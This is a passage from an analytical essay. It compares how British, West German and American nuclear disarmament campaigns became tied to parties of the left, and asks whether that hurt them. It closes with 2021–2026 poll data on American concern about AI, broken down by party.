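Schmidt's coalition broke up in 1982, mainly over the economy, and Helmut Kohl of the Christian Democrats replaced him. In the election of March 1983, the SPD avoided a firm commitment either way on the missiles. Its share of the vote fell from 42.9 to 38.2 percent, while the Greens won 5.6 percent and entered parliament for the first time. The result is poor evidence of what voters thought of the missiles, because unemployment was above two million and the SPD had just lost power in a quarrel about the budget.

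The SPD settled its position on the missiles once it was in opposition. At a special conference in November 1983, all but a handful of about 400 delegates voted against them, with Schmidt in the minority. Days later, parliament approved their deployment by 286 votes to 226, and the first missiles arrived almost immediately. In the 1987 election, the SPD won 37 percent of the vote and the Greens 8.3 percent.

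West German voting rules gave seats to any party with at least 5 percent of the vote. In Britain the Alliance won 25.4 percent in 1983 but got 23 of 650 seats, because a candidate had to come first in a constituency to win a seat. British disarmers who wanted seats in parliament had little choice but Labour. *The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election* notes that new environmentalist parties often took up nuclear weapons elsewhere in Western Europe, while in Britain the issue divided the established parties.

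### What the movements gained and lost

At two general elections, CND got Labour, one of the main parties, to promise what it wanted. In *Speech by Joan Ruddock at CND Rally on June 12*, given three days after the first of these elections, in 1983, Ruddock said the campaign had made nuclear weapons a major issue but had suffered along with everything else Labour stood for. She denied that an election result could stop a mass movement, and she had a point, since more than 200,000 people joined CND's largest demonstration yet that October, and by 1985 it had about 110,000 members.

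CND lost the chance to campaign against cruise missiles alone, a position most of the public supported. Jones found that a Conservative group, Tories Against Cruise and Trident, had little influence on its party. Even a Labour victory might not have led to disarmament. *Selling or Selling Out Nuclear Disarmament?* (2012) concludes that Kinnock was already moving back towards conventional defence policy before the 1987 election, as the prospect of power came closer.

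West Germany's campaigners of 1958 got money, staff and a platform from the SPD, but lost them within about a year. Their successors depended less on the party, so its caution in early 1983 did them less harm. When the SPD turned against the missiles that November, they gained a powerful ally, though it could not stop the deployment. The Greens gave them a lasting voice in parliament, but a party that grows out of a movement can also change its position in office. In 2022 a coalition that included the Greens decided to buy F-35 aircraft to carry American nuclear bombs.

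Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in a 1987 treaty to scrap the cruise missiles at Greenham Common and the American missiles in West Germany, and all of them had gone by 1991. Labour and the SPD were both still in opposition when the treaty was agreed.

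## The Nuclear Freeze in American party politics

The American Democrats took up the Freeze while their opponents held office, as Labour and the SPD did with disarmament. In the spring of 1982, about three-quarters of Americans favoured a freeze, and Republicans were sponsoring it in both chambers of Congress. In 1984 it was in the Democratic platform, and Ronald Reagan won 49 states. People who contrast the Freeze with concern about AI usually have 1984 in mind, but the Freeze, like concern about AI today, had broad support in polls before its leadership became tied to one party. Such support therefore can't show that concern about AI will turn out differently.

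### A Republican amendment and a Republican state

In 1979 the Senate was considering SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed an amendment calling on both superpowers to freeze their deployment of these weapons. According to the historian Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the idea interested Randy Kehler, who began organising the ballot question on a freeze in western Massachusetts. In November 1980 the question passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan won.

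The next breakthrough came in Vermont, which had voted Republican in every presidential election but one since the party's founding. Residents of New England towns meet each March to vote on local business. In 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont towns passed freeze resolutions, according to Bradford Martin's book chapter *Calling to Halt* (Macmillan). In Cornwall, the freeze was on the agenda between a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot. Opponents mostly complained that foreign policy was none of a town's business. A retired army colonel called it "pretty silly" for townspeople to advise the country, though he could see the appeal of a freeze.

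The campaign's leaders worked hard to avoid looking radical. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class". Kehler was a 1960s activist himself, a conscientious objector who had gone to prison. When he first met Harold Willens, the millionaire businessman who financed the California campaign, Willens told him that the movement had to "scrap the 1960s retreads".

On 10 March 1982 Hatfield and Edward Kennedy introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Silvio Conte, a Massachusetts Republican, introduced the same text in the House. William Colby, who had run the CIA under two Republican presidents, endorsed Forsberg's "Call." In a debate printed in the Congressional Record (1983), Senator George Mitchell, a Democrat, cited the conservative columnist James Kilpatrick, who had likened a freeze to calling a truce and wondered why anybody objected.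 Catholic bishops and many evangelicals also sympathized with the freeze.

Some of the Democrats' usual allies were less keen. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, declined to endorse California's freeze question because it wanted the Senate to approve SALT II first.

### What people favoured when they favoured a freeze

An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 percent in favour of a verifiable freeze binding both countries and 18 percent against, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. A *Newsweek* poll the month before had found 60 percent in favour, but 43 percent had not heard of the campaign. Those figures add up to more than 100, so some people must have favoured a freeze without having heard of the campaign. Martin writes that many of the campaign's leaders thought its support was "a mile wide and an inch deep".

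Support also fell by more than half in the New York Times/CBS poll if a freeze would give the Soviets an advantage. This mattered because Reagan said the Soviets already had a "definite margin of superiority", while supporters of the Freeze thought the two arsenals were roughly equal. Most Americans could therefore support a freeze in principle and still agree with Reagan that the Soviets were ahead.

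The day after the November referendums, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that voters had expressed only a general hope. It said that Americans had consistently opposed any agreement or unilateral step that would leave their country weaker, or that would rely on the Soviets to police themselves. The report gave no figures for this, but the New York Times/CBS poll supports the claim about weakness.

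Organisers of the Freeze seem to have had similar worries about trust, judging by how they wrote their ballot questions. In California, Willens had wording added to assure voters that the United States could check on the Soviets. He also removed a passage about moving money from nuclear weapons to social programmes, because polls suggested it could lose the measure almost 10 percent of the vote. New Jersey's organisers kept a passage about money but promised to spend the savings on "human needs and tax reduction", which offered something to voters of both parties. Their question passed in every county.

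Even with the new wording, opponents in California argued that the Soviets would cheat. The actor Charlton Heston said in a television advertisement that the Soviets would not honour a freeze and that nobody could verify one. The question passed by 52 percent to 48, while freeze questions across the country averaged about 60 percent support. Heston may have changed some minds, but administration officials had also toured California, Reagan's home state, to speak against the freeze.

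### Counting the referendums

Accounts of the 1982 referendums give different totals, partly because they count different things, but the statewide results are clear. After Wisconsin's vote in September, California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island approved a freeze on 2 November, and only Arizona rejected it.

The local figures are harder to reconcile. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982) counts 28 state and local ballots in November, of which the campaign won 25. *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a Macmillan textbook page, counts ten states and 37 cities and counties. The textbook's total covers the whole year, but this may not explain the whole difference.

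Martin says that 18 million people voted on the question, which would be 28 percent of the roughly 64 million who voted in that November's House elections. This is close to the textbook's 30 percent and a little below the third that Maar and Wittner give. The campaign still came closer than anyone had before to holding a national referendum on nuclear weapons.

Seven of the eight states that approved a freeze in November had voted for Reagan in 1980, though he had won 44 states in all. One of the seven, North Dakota, had given him 64 percent of its vote. Californians approved the freeze but also elected a Republican senator who opposed it, Pete Wilson, over Governor Jerry Brown, who supported it.

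### Two resolutions called a freeze

The White House took the campaign seriously from early on. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide, Red Cavaney, advised against mocking the freeze's supporters, since their beliefs might have moral roots. James Cicconi, who worked for the chief of staff, thought the administration would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted the language of a freeze.

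Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, and John Warner, a Republican senator from Virginia, had already written the proposal that Reagan endorsed on 31 March, which called for a freeze after reductions. Activists called it the "phony freeze" because the United States could go on building new weapons while negotiators discussed the cuts.

In June the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a resolution for an immediate negotiated freeze. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reports that the vote was 26 to 9, with seven Republicans voting in favor against Reagan's wishes. Lowenthal and Freedman give the vote as 28 to 8.

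When the resolution reached the full House in August, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered a substitute along the lines of Jackson and Warner's. The White House lobbied hard for it, and it won by 204 to 202. The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125.

The table gives the main votes of 1982 and 1983. Its last three party entries are minimums, calculated from the number of seats each party held. The true numbers were probably higher, since neither party voted as a bloc.

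| Date | What the vote decided | Result | Votes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | House committee approved an immediate negotiated freeze | 26–9 or 28–8 | Seven Republicans for |
| August 1982 | House substituted a freeze after reductions | 204–202 | At least ten Democrats for |
| May 1983 | House passed an amended freeze | 278–149 | At least nine Republicans for |
| October 1983 | Senate tabled (set aside) Kennedy's freeze | 58–40 | At least three Democrats for |

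### How the House weakened the freeze

The November 1982 elections produced a House that would pass a freeze. Martin puts the campaign's gain at 26 votes, which is also the number of seats the Democrats gained. The match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the campaign gained votes mainly by replacing Republicans rather than persuading them.

Activists already had reason to be disappointed with the text, because Kennedy and Hatfield had asked the superpowers to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze, whereas Forsberg had wanted them to stop. In March 1983 supporters had enough votes to defeat an attempt to exempt Reagan's nuclear build-up and another to make the freeze only an option, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. Opponents then turned to delay and a long series of amendments. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* reports that the debate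 took 42 hours over six days.

By the time the House voted on 4 May, it had accepted many conditions, which Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarises. The United States could keep modernising and deploying nuclear weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, it could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. Submarines were exempt, and NATO could go ahead with its new missiles in Europe if there was no agreement.

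A late amendment did more to change the idea itself, because it would end any freeze that negotiators did not follow with reductions "within a reasonable, specified period of time". Forsberg had proposed a freeze as a first step worth taking even if reductions took years to follow.

Both sides claimed victory. Democrats pointed out that the resolution still put the freeze before reductions. Robert Michel, the Republican leader in the House, said that "the pure 'freeze' has lost" and compared the resolution to 50 pounds of jello. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called it "greatly improved" but still would not support it. The resolution would not have bound him. Within weeks Congress voted to fund the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a real freeze would have stopped.

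Party lines were also becoming clearer. Mackay found that Illinois's Republicans voted against the resolution and its Democrats for it, with the Chicago Democrat William Lipinski the one clear exception. Illinois is only one state, but its members divided much more closely along party lines than the committee had the previous June, when seven Republicans defied Reagan.

### The Senate finds something else to agree on

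The Senate had a Republican majority, and Kennedy did not expect to win there. According to the National Academies' account, supporters wanted every senator on record before the election year. On 31 October 1983 Kennedy offered the freeze as an amendment to a debt limit bill.

Charles Percy, the Illinois Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the amendment but said that people from all parts of the political spectrum wanted the government to halt the arms race. He objected that a total freeze would be very hard to verify and would undercut European allies who had agreed to take American missiles.

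William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, put the second objection more sharply. The Soviet Union had about 360 SS-20 missiles, which could reach Western Europe, and NATO had not yet deployed the missiles it planned in response. Cohen said a freeze would not really be mutual, because it would leave NATO with no missiles of this kind. This was a serious argument, although other American nuclear weapons also protected Western Europe. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, replied that he supported both the freeze and NATO's plan, because NATO would need its missiles unless the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement.

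Cohen also recalled that when he asked fellow senators who supported the freeze whether they wanted him to cut the new Trident submarine from the defence budget, they told him, "For God's sake, don't touch the Trident." Others, he said, still wanted new bombers. One explained that the resolution was only a moral statement and would not bind anybody.

Cohen wanted a "build-down", in which each country would retire up to two old warheads for every new one it deployed. Prominent Democrats such as Sam Nunn and Al Gore liked the idea, and Reagan had put a version of it into his negotiating position. According to a *New York Times* editorial that Cohen read out, a dozen or more senators who supported the freeze also liked the build-down. After the Senate tabled Kennedy's amendment by 58 votes to 40, it voted 84 to 13 to keep the build-down alive. Senators risked little in this second vote, because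 the sponsors had agreed to withdraw their proposal afterwards. Still, the vote shows that senators of both parties wanted a way to support arms control, and that many were willing to back one that allowed new weapons.

Kennedy tried again later in the same Congress and lost by 55 to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*.

### Into the Democratic platform

While Congress debated the Freeze, it was becoming part of the Democrats' case against Reagan. In the summer of 1982, the party had endorsed it at a conference meant to set its agenda for that year's elections and the next presidential one. Kennedy had been considering a run for president when he introduced his resolution. Alan Cranston, a California senator who helped lead the fight for the Freeze, did run and made it his main issue. He withdrew early in 1984 after doing badly in the New Hampshire primary.

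Reagan's opposition helps explain this move. The campaign could try to change the president's policy by persuading him or by replacing him, and he had rejected the freeze within weeks of its arrival in Congress. His claim that foreign agents had helped start the campaign made persuasion look even less likely. The freeze also gave the Democrats a popular issue on which Reagan looked dangerous.

In December 1983 the campaign's national conference decided to ask its supporters in Congress to suspend weapons funding instead of making another statement of opinion. The suspension would cover warhead tests and the testing and deployment of new ballistic missiles, and would apply only if the Soviets stopped too. According to the National Academies' account, this split the campaign's supporters in Congress and reduced their number, because members could no longer back the freeze and also vote for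 the MX missile.

Activists divided over the presidential primaries as well. Some supported Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, while those most concerned with winning preferred Walter Mondale, a former vice president and long-standing supporter of the freeze. Mondale won the nomination. Under the party's platform, a Democratic president would temporarily halt several kinds of weapons testing and deployment from 20 January 1985, his first day in office, as long as the Soviets did the same. These halts were meant to lead quickly to a negotiated freeze on all nuclear weapons.

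This platform came 27 months after the AP/NBC poll. Public support had barely changed in the meantime, since polls in 1983 still averaged 72 percent. Different people were now speaking for the Freeze and attacking it, which a poll about the policy would not have shown.

Freeze Voter '84, the campaign's electoral arm, worked to defeat Reagan, but Mondale won only Minnesota and the District of Columbia. This result shouldn't be read as a vote against the freeze, because the economy was growing fast, Mondale had promised to raise taxes, and Maar says Mondale never made arms control a defining issue. Reagan had also changed his tone. In a January 1984 speech, he imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding that they had much in common.

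### Did politicians and Star Wars stop the Freeze?

Maar gives two reasons why such a large movement could not make its demand decisive in 1984. First, politicians used the popularity of a freeze to win elections and then weakened the proposal. Second, Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down incoming missiles that critics called "Star Wars", took away the campaign's momentum. Maar therefore sees the Freeze as a victim of its own success, because its ideas spread to people who were less committed to them.

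The votes for the MX and Cohen's story about the Trident both support his first reason. But a stronger resolution would not have got further, because the Senate would have rejected it, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed even the weak one, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. When campaigners did ask for something binding, they lost supporters. Few members of Congress were willing to give up new weapons, and the amendments may have hidden this more than they caused it.

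Martin instead thinks the campaign was too polite, and that without a radical wing nobody was pressing politicians to make real concessions to the moderates. This is hard to test. A more radical campaign might have frightened Congress into doing more, but it might also have lost the support of Vermont's retired colonels and firehouse committees.

The argument that SDI was a cause rests partly on what Reagan's allies hoped it would do. In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Reagan that defensive technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. A Heritage Foundation writer predicted that missile defence would turn the movement "inside out". Reagan announced SDI on television on 23 March 1983, during the House debate.

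There is little sign that the speech turned the public against a freeze. The House passed its freeze resolution six weeks later by a margin of 129 votes, and polls showed about as much support for a freeze in 1983 as in 1982. SDI more plausibly helped Reagan by giving people who feared nuclear war a reason to trust him. A voter could now support a freeze and still believe the president had his own plan to make nuclear weapons useless.

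Events hurt the campaign too. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Maar thinks this made Americans less willing to trust an agreement with Moscow. When the Soviet Union proposed a freeze at the United Nations the next month, few Americans paid attention.

The campaign remained a separate organisation for about two years after Mondale's defeat. In 1987 it merged with SANE, and the combined group worked on many issues besides a freeze.

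## Whether party ties are what held the nuclear campaigns back

In 1987, the year the Freeze campaign merged with SANE, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It scrapped a whole class of missiles that a freeze would only have stopped from multiplying, and the American who signed it was the president whom the campaign had tried to remove. It is tempting to conclude that the cause had needed to escape the left. That conclusion depends on three premises:

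1. The campaigns became tied to the left.
2. The tie cost them public support, or access to people in power.
3. Without the tie, they would have achieved more.

### Testing the premises

The campaigns of the 1980s did become tied to the left. CND worked through Labour, and the Freeze ended up in the Democratic platform. The American campaign against nuclear tests is less clear. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, called for the United States to stop testing hydrogen bombs. In *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis on public opinion and arms control, Graham (1989) found that opinion on testing split sharply by party during that election and for six months afterwards. The split then faded, and in 1958 Dwight Eisenhower, the Republican who had beaten Stevenson, proposed a one-year halt to tests. An issue's association with one party can evidently fade, at least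 when the other party's leader takes up part of the demand.

It is harder to show that party ties reduced public support for the campaigns. Support for the Freeze was about the same in 1983 as in 1982, despite Reagan's attacks on it. But the Democrats did not put it in their platform until 1984, so these polls can't show whether that step reduced support. Stevenson's proposal was unpopular, but Graham attributes this to its terms. Most Americans opposed the United States stopping tests alone and favoured a ban that also bound the Soviet Union.

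The loss of access to officials is easier to see. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had considered the Freeze a potential "partisan political threat" to the president's re-election. McFarlane chaired a group of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and told them to travel the country speaking against it. Officials who see a campaign this way are unlikely to invite its leaders to discuss policy. But a threat to re-election also gives a president a reason to make concessions, so the party tie may have given the campaign some leverage.

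The third premise can be tested by comparing the 1980s, when the campaign had ties to the Democrats, with an earlier period when it had no party tie. SANE had none in 1963, when both it and President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests. According to Graham, a private survey of senators that spring showed that a total ban would fall ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Critics, including several prominent Democrats, doubted that the United States could detect Soviet underground tests, and the military and the weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing. The treaty therefore still allowed underground tests, so SANE got only part of what it wanted even without a party tie.

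### Rival explanations

Relations with the Soviet Union probably mattered more than party ties. Graham thinks the Cuban missile crisis gave the final push to the test ban treaty of 1963, and that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan helped put an end to the SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter had signed in 1979. Both events would have had much the same effect whichever party the campaigners voted for.

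The Senate also became much more willing to restrict nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1983 Kennedy's freeze amendment got 40 votes. In 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 to suspend American nuclear tests for nine months and end them after 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reports that 17 Republicans voted for this, against the wishes of the Republican president, George H. W. Bush. The Democrats had more seats by then, and halting tests is a smaller step than a freeze, but the end of the Cold War must explain much of the difference.

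Presidents could also weaken a campaign by adopting part of its demand. In April 1982 Reagan told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you", and began saying that such a war could not be won and must never be fought. Graham argues that the Freeze grew because Reagan had abandoned arms control, and "withered and died" when he resumed negotiations. The dates only partly fit this argument, because the Freeze won most of its referendums in November 1982, after American and Soviet negotiators had begun talks on long-range weapons in June.

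News coverage is another possible explanation. After the 1963 treaty, tests moved underground and fallout stopped being news, so the campaign against testing may well have lost its audience because of a first agreement. That can't explain the decline of the Freeze, because Wittner says coverage fell off rapidly after 1983, four years before the INF Treaty. Since the campaign against testing also shrank, a campaign can evidently lose momentum without a party tie.

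Finally, many voters barely noticed arms control. A large minority had not heard of the Freeze. Graham found that before the INF Treaty, only 43 percent of Americans knew that their country and the Soviet Union had ever concluded an arms control treaty. Awareness of particular nuclear weapons was about twice as high. Arms control is unlikely to matter much to supporters who know this little about it, so a politician can ignore their support at little risk, whichever party the cause belongs to.

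### Two treaties that passed

The Senate approved the test ban treaty under a Democratic president and the INF Treaty under a Republican one. The INF figures for each party are ranges because two senators did not vote, and the calculation assumes only that the Senate had 54 Democrats and 46 Republicans.

| Treaty | Democrats for | Democrats against | Republicans for | Republicans against | Total |
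|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 55 | 11 | 25 | 8 | 80–19 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 51–53 | 1 | 40–42 | 4 | 93–5 |

Democrats held about two-thirds of the Senate seats in 1963, but Kennedy still needed Republican votes for the test ban treaty. His party had a large conservative wing, mostly from the South, as the history blog Fascinating Politics points out in *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

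The White House was careful about who was publicly associated with the treaty. According to Graham, it would not let Stevenson attend the signing in Moscow but encouraged senators to go and represent the country. Thomas Dodd, the senator who had accused SANE of harbouring communists, had co-sponsored a resolution for a limited test ban in May. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, got a promise of more underground tests and of readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere.

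Republican leaders sent conflicting party cues on the treaty. Everett Dirksen, who led the party in the Senate, came to support it after having "grave doubts", according to Time's *The Congress*. Barry Goldwater, the leading contender for the next Republican presidential nomination, wanted Soviet troops to leave Cuba first. The Senate rejected his condition by 75 votes to 17, according to the University Daily Kansan's *Goldwater Ties A-Treaty to Cuba Policy* (1963).

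The Senate approved the INF Treaty 93-5 in 1988, though even optimistic supporters had expected about ten senators to vote against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. The most determined opponent was Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican from North Carolina. No attempt to amend the treaty's text won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text*. Democrats were mainly responsible for getting the treaty approved in time for Reagan's Moscow summit, while some conservative Republicans were content to let the debate drag on.

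Reagan could deliver this because he was trusted by hawks, people who relied on military strength and distrusted agreements with adversaries. Few voters can judge for themselves whether a treaty's inspections will catch cheating, so they consider who is recommending it. A president who has spent years warning that the Soviets cheat seems unlikely to accept a weak deal, so his signature gives doubtful voters some reason to trust the treaty. An endorsement from the Freeze campaign would have given them very little reason, even if the campaign was right, because it had wanted an agreement all along.

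Reagan also had an advantage in the vote count, because Democrats mostly favoured arms control already and he only had to persuade enough of his own party. A Democratic president, with at most the same 53 Democratic votes, would have needed at least 13 Republican votes, and Republican leaders might have gained by denying him a success.

Graham thinks people exaggerate this advantage. Richard Nixon's strongest supporters initially disliked the idea of SALT I, an agreement to limit missile defences, but came to support it once they saw it as his. Graham estimates that a conservative president can win over about 10 percent of the public this way. Nixon did not need their support, because the Senate approved the treaty by 88 to 2, but a shift of that size could decide a closer vote.

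In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty against underground nuclear tests, which shows what can happen without such a president. All 45 Democratic senators had signed a letter asking for hearings on it. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, was confident he had the votes to defeat it and called for a quick vote, according to the Arms Control Association. Only four Republicans voted for it, compared with the 17 who had voted to end testing seven years earlier. Cold War rivalry can't explain the defeat, because the Soviet Union no longer existed. Party may not explain the whole drop in Republican votes, since some of the 17 had left the Senate and a permanent treaty is a bigger commitment than a law Congress can repeal. Even so, this is better evidence than anything from the 1980s that party identity can defeat an arms control agreement. But the identity of Bill Clinton, the president who had signed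 the treaty, probably mattered more than that of the campaigners.

### How large a majority is enough?

Graham proposed something close to the idea that a large enough majority always gets its way. If that were true, party ties would matter only by reducing public support. He reviewed more than 500 opinion surveys from 1938 to 1988 and compared them with government decisions on four initiatives: the 1940s plan for international control of atomic energy, the test ban, SALT I and SALT II. He divided each initiative into four stages (getting on the president's agenda, negotiation, ratification and implementation) and looked for evidence that officials had known what the public thought.

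| Public support | Graham's name for it | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Plurality | Rarely influences decisions |
| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening |
| 60–69% | Consensus | Succeeds even against powerful officials |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | Makes the government act and deters opponents |
| 80% or more | Virtual unanimity | Sweeps opposition away |

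Graham's main example of a president defying a majority is Eisenhower's halt to nuclear testing. Most Americans wanted tests to continue, and Eisenhower was popular enough to stop them anyway, but critics kept up the pressure. After the Soviets resumed testing in 1961, support for American tests became nearly unanimous, and Kennedy resumed them.

The Freeze does not fit these thresholds well. Its average support of 72 percent should have made the government act and discouraged anyone from opposing it, but Reagan fought it openly and won re-election. Graham could reply that the public really wanted negotiations, which it got, and that too few people had heard of the Freeze. But then the prediction depends on which poll question one picks. While the Senate was considering SALT II, about 70 percent of Americans favoured arms control talks in general, but support for the treaty itself peaked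 at about 40 percent, so anyone using the first figure would have wrongly predicted success.

Graham also drew the thresholds from the four cases he used them to explain, so their fit to those cases is not an independent test. He set the level for a consensus near two-thirds because the Senate needs two-thirds to approve a treaty, but senators don't divide as the public does. In 1999, News On 6 reports, Democrats said polls showed that most Americans favoured the test ban treaty, but fewer than half of senators voted for it. The thresholds are useful as a rough ranking, since a 75 percent majority is harder to resist than a 55 percent one, but they are poor at predicting particular decisions.

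Graham also measured how far each group's answers were from the national average. He counted a difference of under three points as no division and one of 18 or more as extreme. The gap between the parties can be about twice either party's distance from the average, because they may be on opposite sides of it. He found little division by party over the test ban, except around the 1956 election. Division was still low over SALT I but had grown by the time of SALT II. In his summary, Graham writes that division along party and demographic lines increased after the Vietnam War, but in his chapters he writes that the trend began before it.

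He does not think this division caused arms control to fail. He thinks it explains neither the 30-point gap between support for talks and support for SALT II nor the later fall in support for the treaty. He attributes the fall to the Carter administration's technical message and its opponents' more skilful one. He makes a good case about voters, but he did not measure division among party leaders. His own account of SALT II includes strong opposition from the Republican right, which is a party cue. His four cases also end in 1980, before the Freeze became a Democratic cause.

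### Did the campaigns succeed anyway?

Wittner rejects the idea that the campaigns failed. He argues that public pressure changed what Reagan said and then what he wanted. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, met leaders of the Western campaigns and publicly credited antiwar organisations with influencing his thinking. He stopped Soviet tests without waiting for the United States and agreed to remove the missiles from Europe. By the early 1990s, Wittner writes, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. This slightly overstates the change, since the American navy was still deploying new Trident missiles.

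If Wittner is right, the campaigns won much of what they wanted while one American party was closely identified with their cause. Part of their influence came through the Soviet government, and siding with the Democrats did not hurt them there.

The timing is the hardest fact for him to explain. The Freeze was strongest in 1982 and 1983, when the superpowers reached no arms agreement. They signed the INF Treaty after the campaign had dwindled, and the biggest change in between was Gorbachev's arrival. He had a struggling economy and good reasons to cut military spending, as well as a motive to flatter Western campaigners whose governments he wanted to influence. Reagan had already proposed scrapping the missiles in November 1981, before the Freeze reached Congress. Protest in Western Europe had probably encouraged that proposal, so the campaigns still deserve some credit, but they could not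 bring to power a Soviet leader willing to accept it.

This objection to Wittner doesn't support the argument that party ties held the nuclear campaigns back. If the superpowers could not agree until Gorbachev took office, more Republican support for the Freeze in 1983 would probably not have produced a treaty that year.

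## What polls show about concern over AI by party

Worry about AI is common in both American parties, as support for the Freeze was in 1982. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023, but Democrats now express more concern on most questions. The party gap ranges from almost nothing to 24 points depending on the question, even among polls from the same month, so people can find a recent poll to support almost any claim about how partisan AI has become.

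### Pew's repeated question

Pew has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned. The totals come from Pew Research Center (2026), and most of the party figures come from Anderson and Bishop. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which puts the gap between the parties at about 15 points that year.

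| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | about 46 | about −15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 | +1 |

Between 2021 and 2023 worry rose by similar amounts in both parties. Most of the rise came after December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. (In 2021 the question also explained what AI programs do. Pew had dropped this by December 2022, when the total was still only 38 percent, so the change of wording probably mattered little.)

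From 2023 to 2025, the Democratic figure rose by five points and the Republican figure fell by nine, which left the parties level in June 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the change in the gap came from Republicans becoming less worried. The total hardly moved because the two changes almost cancelled out.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, but it breaks this figure down only by age, not by party. If each party had kept changing at its 2023–2025 pace, about 53 or 54 percent of Democrats and 45 or 46 percent of Republicans would have been more concerned, putting Democrats about 8 points higher. The total isn't enough to confirm this estimate. If the parties were equal in size, 52 percent overall could mean 52 percent of each party, or 60 percent of Democrats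 and 44 percent of Republicans.

The gap between the parties may have grown, though the evidence from age groups is weak. In a year, concern rose from 47 to 55 percent among adults under 30, who lean Democratic, and fell from 52 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64. But concern also rose by three points among people over 65.

Even in 2025, Democrats were the more negative party on other questions. A poll that year for the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC) found that 37 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans thought AI would do more to hurt than help the environment. Democrats were also more negative about AI's effect on the economy, by 6 points, and on people's own lives, by 7 points, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*.

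### Other polls from 2025 and 2026

Several universities have polled Americans about AI and broken down the results by party. Vanderbilt University surveyed 1,032 adults in February 2026 (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*). The University of Maryland survey that asked about autonomous weapons also asked its 1,202 respondents about domestic AI rules in July and August 2025 (Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about risks to society in July 2026.

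The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is especially useful because 1,241 people took part in both surveys.

News organisations sponsor many of the other polls. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 people for the September 2026 poll that Labow describes. Fox News (2026) polled voters in May. The polling company YouGov asks about AI in its regular surveys for *The Economist*. The table uses YouGov's figures from May (YouGov, 2026), July (YouGov) and September (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

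| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Axios, February 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 56 | 61 | −5 |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | AI that makes important decisions about people should first pass a government test | 81 | 84 | −3 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85 | 84 | +1 |
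| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41 | 36 | +5 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest should be the priority | 83 | 77 | +6 |
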